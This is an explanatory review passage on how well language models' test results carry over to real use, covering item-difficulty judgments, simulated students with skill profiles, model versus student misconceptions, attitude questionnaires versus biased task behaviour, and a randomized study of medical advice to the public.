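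Brant and colleagues translated the questions into English and replaced pictures with text descriptions that contained some mistakes. The models therefore judged slightly different questions from the ones the students answered. This may explain some of the weak correlations, but it is hard to see why it would make every model underestimate how difficult the questions were.

More capable models can be worse at judging how difficult questions are. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used reading and writing questions that the publisher of a college admission test had labelled easy, medium or hard. The table shows how two OpenAI models classified the hard questions among the 217 in the test set.

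| Model | Called easy | Called medium | Called hard | Correct on all 217 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 52% | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57% | 38% | 5% | 37% |

Random guessing among three labels would be right about 33% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did only slightly better. It labeled about 83% of all the questions easy, but its labels still had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the real ones, so they partly reflected which questions were harder.

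Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger models suffer from a "curse of knowledge", meaning that someone who can easily answer a question has trouble noticing its difficulty. Two of their results with GPT-5 fit this explanation. Its labels were most accurate when it did the least reasoning, and they improved considerably when the prompt told it to respond as a weak student. But the comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 can't isolate the effect of capability, because OpenAI also changed how it trained the models.

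These findings are not good evidence that GPT-5.4 reads badly. Zhou and colleagues report that human experts' ratings also agree only moderately with students' results. The findings matter more to teachers who ask a model to write a hard question, since the model may be poor at predicting what students find hard.

Zhou and colleagues had more success by telling models what a student could and could not do. They used 15 fraction-subtraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered, and divided the task into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. For each of 536 simulated students, the model received a profile stating which skills the student had, then answered as that student.

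When Gemini 3.0 Flash answered without student profiles, the item difficulties estimated from its answers had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with the real ones, and the typical error was 6.31 units. When simulated students were given profiles, with a virtual coin toss deciding whether each student had each skill, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the error fell to 1.30. Giving the profiles the same frequencies as in the real class raised the correlation to 0.90 and lowered the error to 0.90.

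Much of the difference in difficulty between problems came from the profiles. If half the simulated students have each skill, independently of the others, then half can solve a problem that needs one skill but only one in eight can solve a problem that needs three. The model mainly had to work out which skills each problem required and answer accordingly. In the most successful condition, Zhou and colleagues also took the frequencies from the same students whose results they were trying to reproduce. The experiment is good evidence that a model can follow a description of a student's gaps, but it doesn't suggest that the model has similar gaps itself.

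### From errors to misconceptions

People who write multiple-choice questions base the wrong options on typical mistakes. If a pupil chooses 2/5 as the answer to 1/2 + 1/3, the teacher can be fairly sure that the pupil added the numerators and added the denominators. The option is informative because many pupils make this mistake and few would arrive at 2/5 in another way.

Säuberli and colleagues checked whether models give more probability to the wrong options that more students choose. Large models put nearly all their probability on one option, so they first spread it out to match the students' answers as closely as possible. They then measured how far the probabilities of all four options differed from the shares of students who chose them.

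The baseline was a formula that always gave the correct option the same high probability and divided the rest equally among the wrong ones. To beat it, a model would need to give extra probability to the wrong options that students actually chose. Only a few very large models did significantly better than the formula, and only on the B1 reading questions. In one example, a small Qwen model gave almost no probability to a wrong option that many students chose.

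The test is weaker for strong models, because if a model is 99.9% sure of the right answer, the remaining 0.1% may be little evidence of what it would choose if it didn't know. Smaller models should be a better test because they make more real mistakes, but their preferences among the wrong options were no more like those of students. On these school subjects, a model's wrong answer is a poor guide to a human misconception, which counts against the assumption behind keystone sets that models and people make the same mistakes.

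The result doesn't apply to all errors. Models misread garden-path sentences in much the same way as people and accept similar lures in n-back tasks. A tester would have to show that the errors match for each kind of test, and even then the same error could have different causes in models and people.

The models' probabilities for the correct answers were much more similar to one another than to people's results. It may therefore be possible to compile a list of typical model mistakes, as teachers have done for pupils. But the 18 models came from only four families, and Strugatski and Alexandron found differences among the leading chatbots, so such a list might soon be out of date.

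### From attitude scores to behaviour

Attitude tests are useful if the scores help predict how a person will act. Jung and colleagues tested this by pairing three questionnaires with tasks people might give a chatbot.

| Questionnaire | Task | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Writing reference letters for men and women | Differences in the use of stereotypical words |
| Racism | Recommending where to live in a large American city | Whether white users got better-off neighbourhoods than Black users |
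| Morality | Advising people on everyday dilemmas | Whether the advice favoured the value in question, such as loyalty to authority |

Models that scored higher on racism tended to score higher on sexism, with a correlation of 0.47, and two other relationships found in people also appeared. A tester who compared the questionnaires only with one another might therefore have called them valid.

Correlations between the models' scores and their behaviour on the tasks were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models with lower scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and community, which can count against a candidate for a management job.

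Some of the scores were also unstable. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. An unstable score can't predict much, but instability alone would push the correlations towards zero rather than make them negative.

The negative correlations are less certain than the lack of a strong positive one. Jung and colleagues tested 17 models, one of which couldn't do the tasks. If the other 16 were unrelated and there were no real relationship to find, 95% of studies would produce correlations between about −0.5 and +0.5 by chance. Many of the models came from the same families, which makes that range wider. The correlation of 0.47 between racism and sexism is encouraging but uncertain for the same reason. Each questionnaire was also compared with only one task, and a different task might have given a different result.

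The mismatch shows that these scores are a bad basis for choosing among these models, but it doesn't explain why the mismatch occurs. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not. This is plausible, but a correlation can't test it. Within a family, larger models tended to score lower on racism but give more biased housing advice. Something that changes with size, such as the amount of safety training or the ability to recognise a questionnaire, could therefore affect both results without either affecting the other.

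For the same reason, a strong positive correlation would not have shown that the questionnaire measured an attitude that causes the behaviour. To test this, researchers could train two copies of one model, only one of them to reject sexist statements, and compare their letters. If the score improved but the letters stayed the same, the training would have changed whatever the questionnaire measures without changing the behaviour that matters.

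### From medical exams to patients

Exam scores can also fail to predict performance because a person has to use the model. By 2025, language models had near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the models' medical knowledge helped members of the public.

Researchers gave 1,298 people short descriptions of medical situations, ten in all, and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or looking after oneself at home. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source the person chose. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups would show the effect of having the model rather than differences in who chooses to consult one.

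When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

Errors in choosing what to do came partly from the models themselves. Even with the full description and no user involved, the models chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases on average, so users who gave the full description and followed the advice exactly would still often have done the wrong thing.

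Naming the condition was different, because the models clearly had the knowledge. In conversation, they mentioned a relevant condition roughly two thirds to three quarters of the time, down from 94.9%. Some of this drop occurred because users left out important symptoms, as real patients do. A doctor would usually ask about them, so the omission is partly the model's failure when it doesn't ask.

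The larger loss came afterwards, when users had often received a relevant suggestion but did not include it in their answer. The users may not be entirely to blame, because the models frequently suggested several conditions, some of them wrong, and someone without medical training has no easy way to choose among them. The experiment shows that access to these models did not help, but it can't show exactly how much of the failure was due to the users and how much to the models, because it did not separately vary what users told the model and how the model presented its suggestions.

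Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by a language model. Neither these simulations nor exam questions predicted the difficulties real people had. The three models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but an exam that supplies all the symptoms in the question can't show whether they are.
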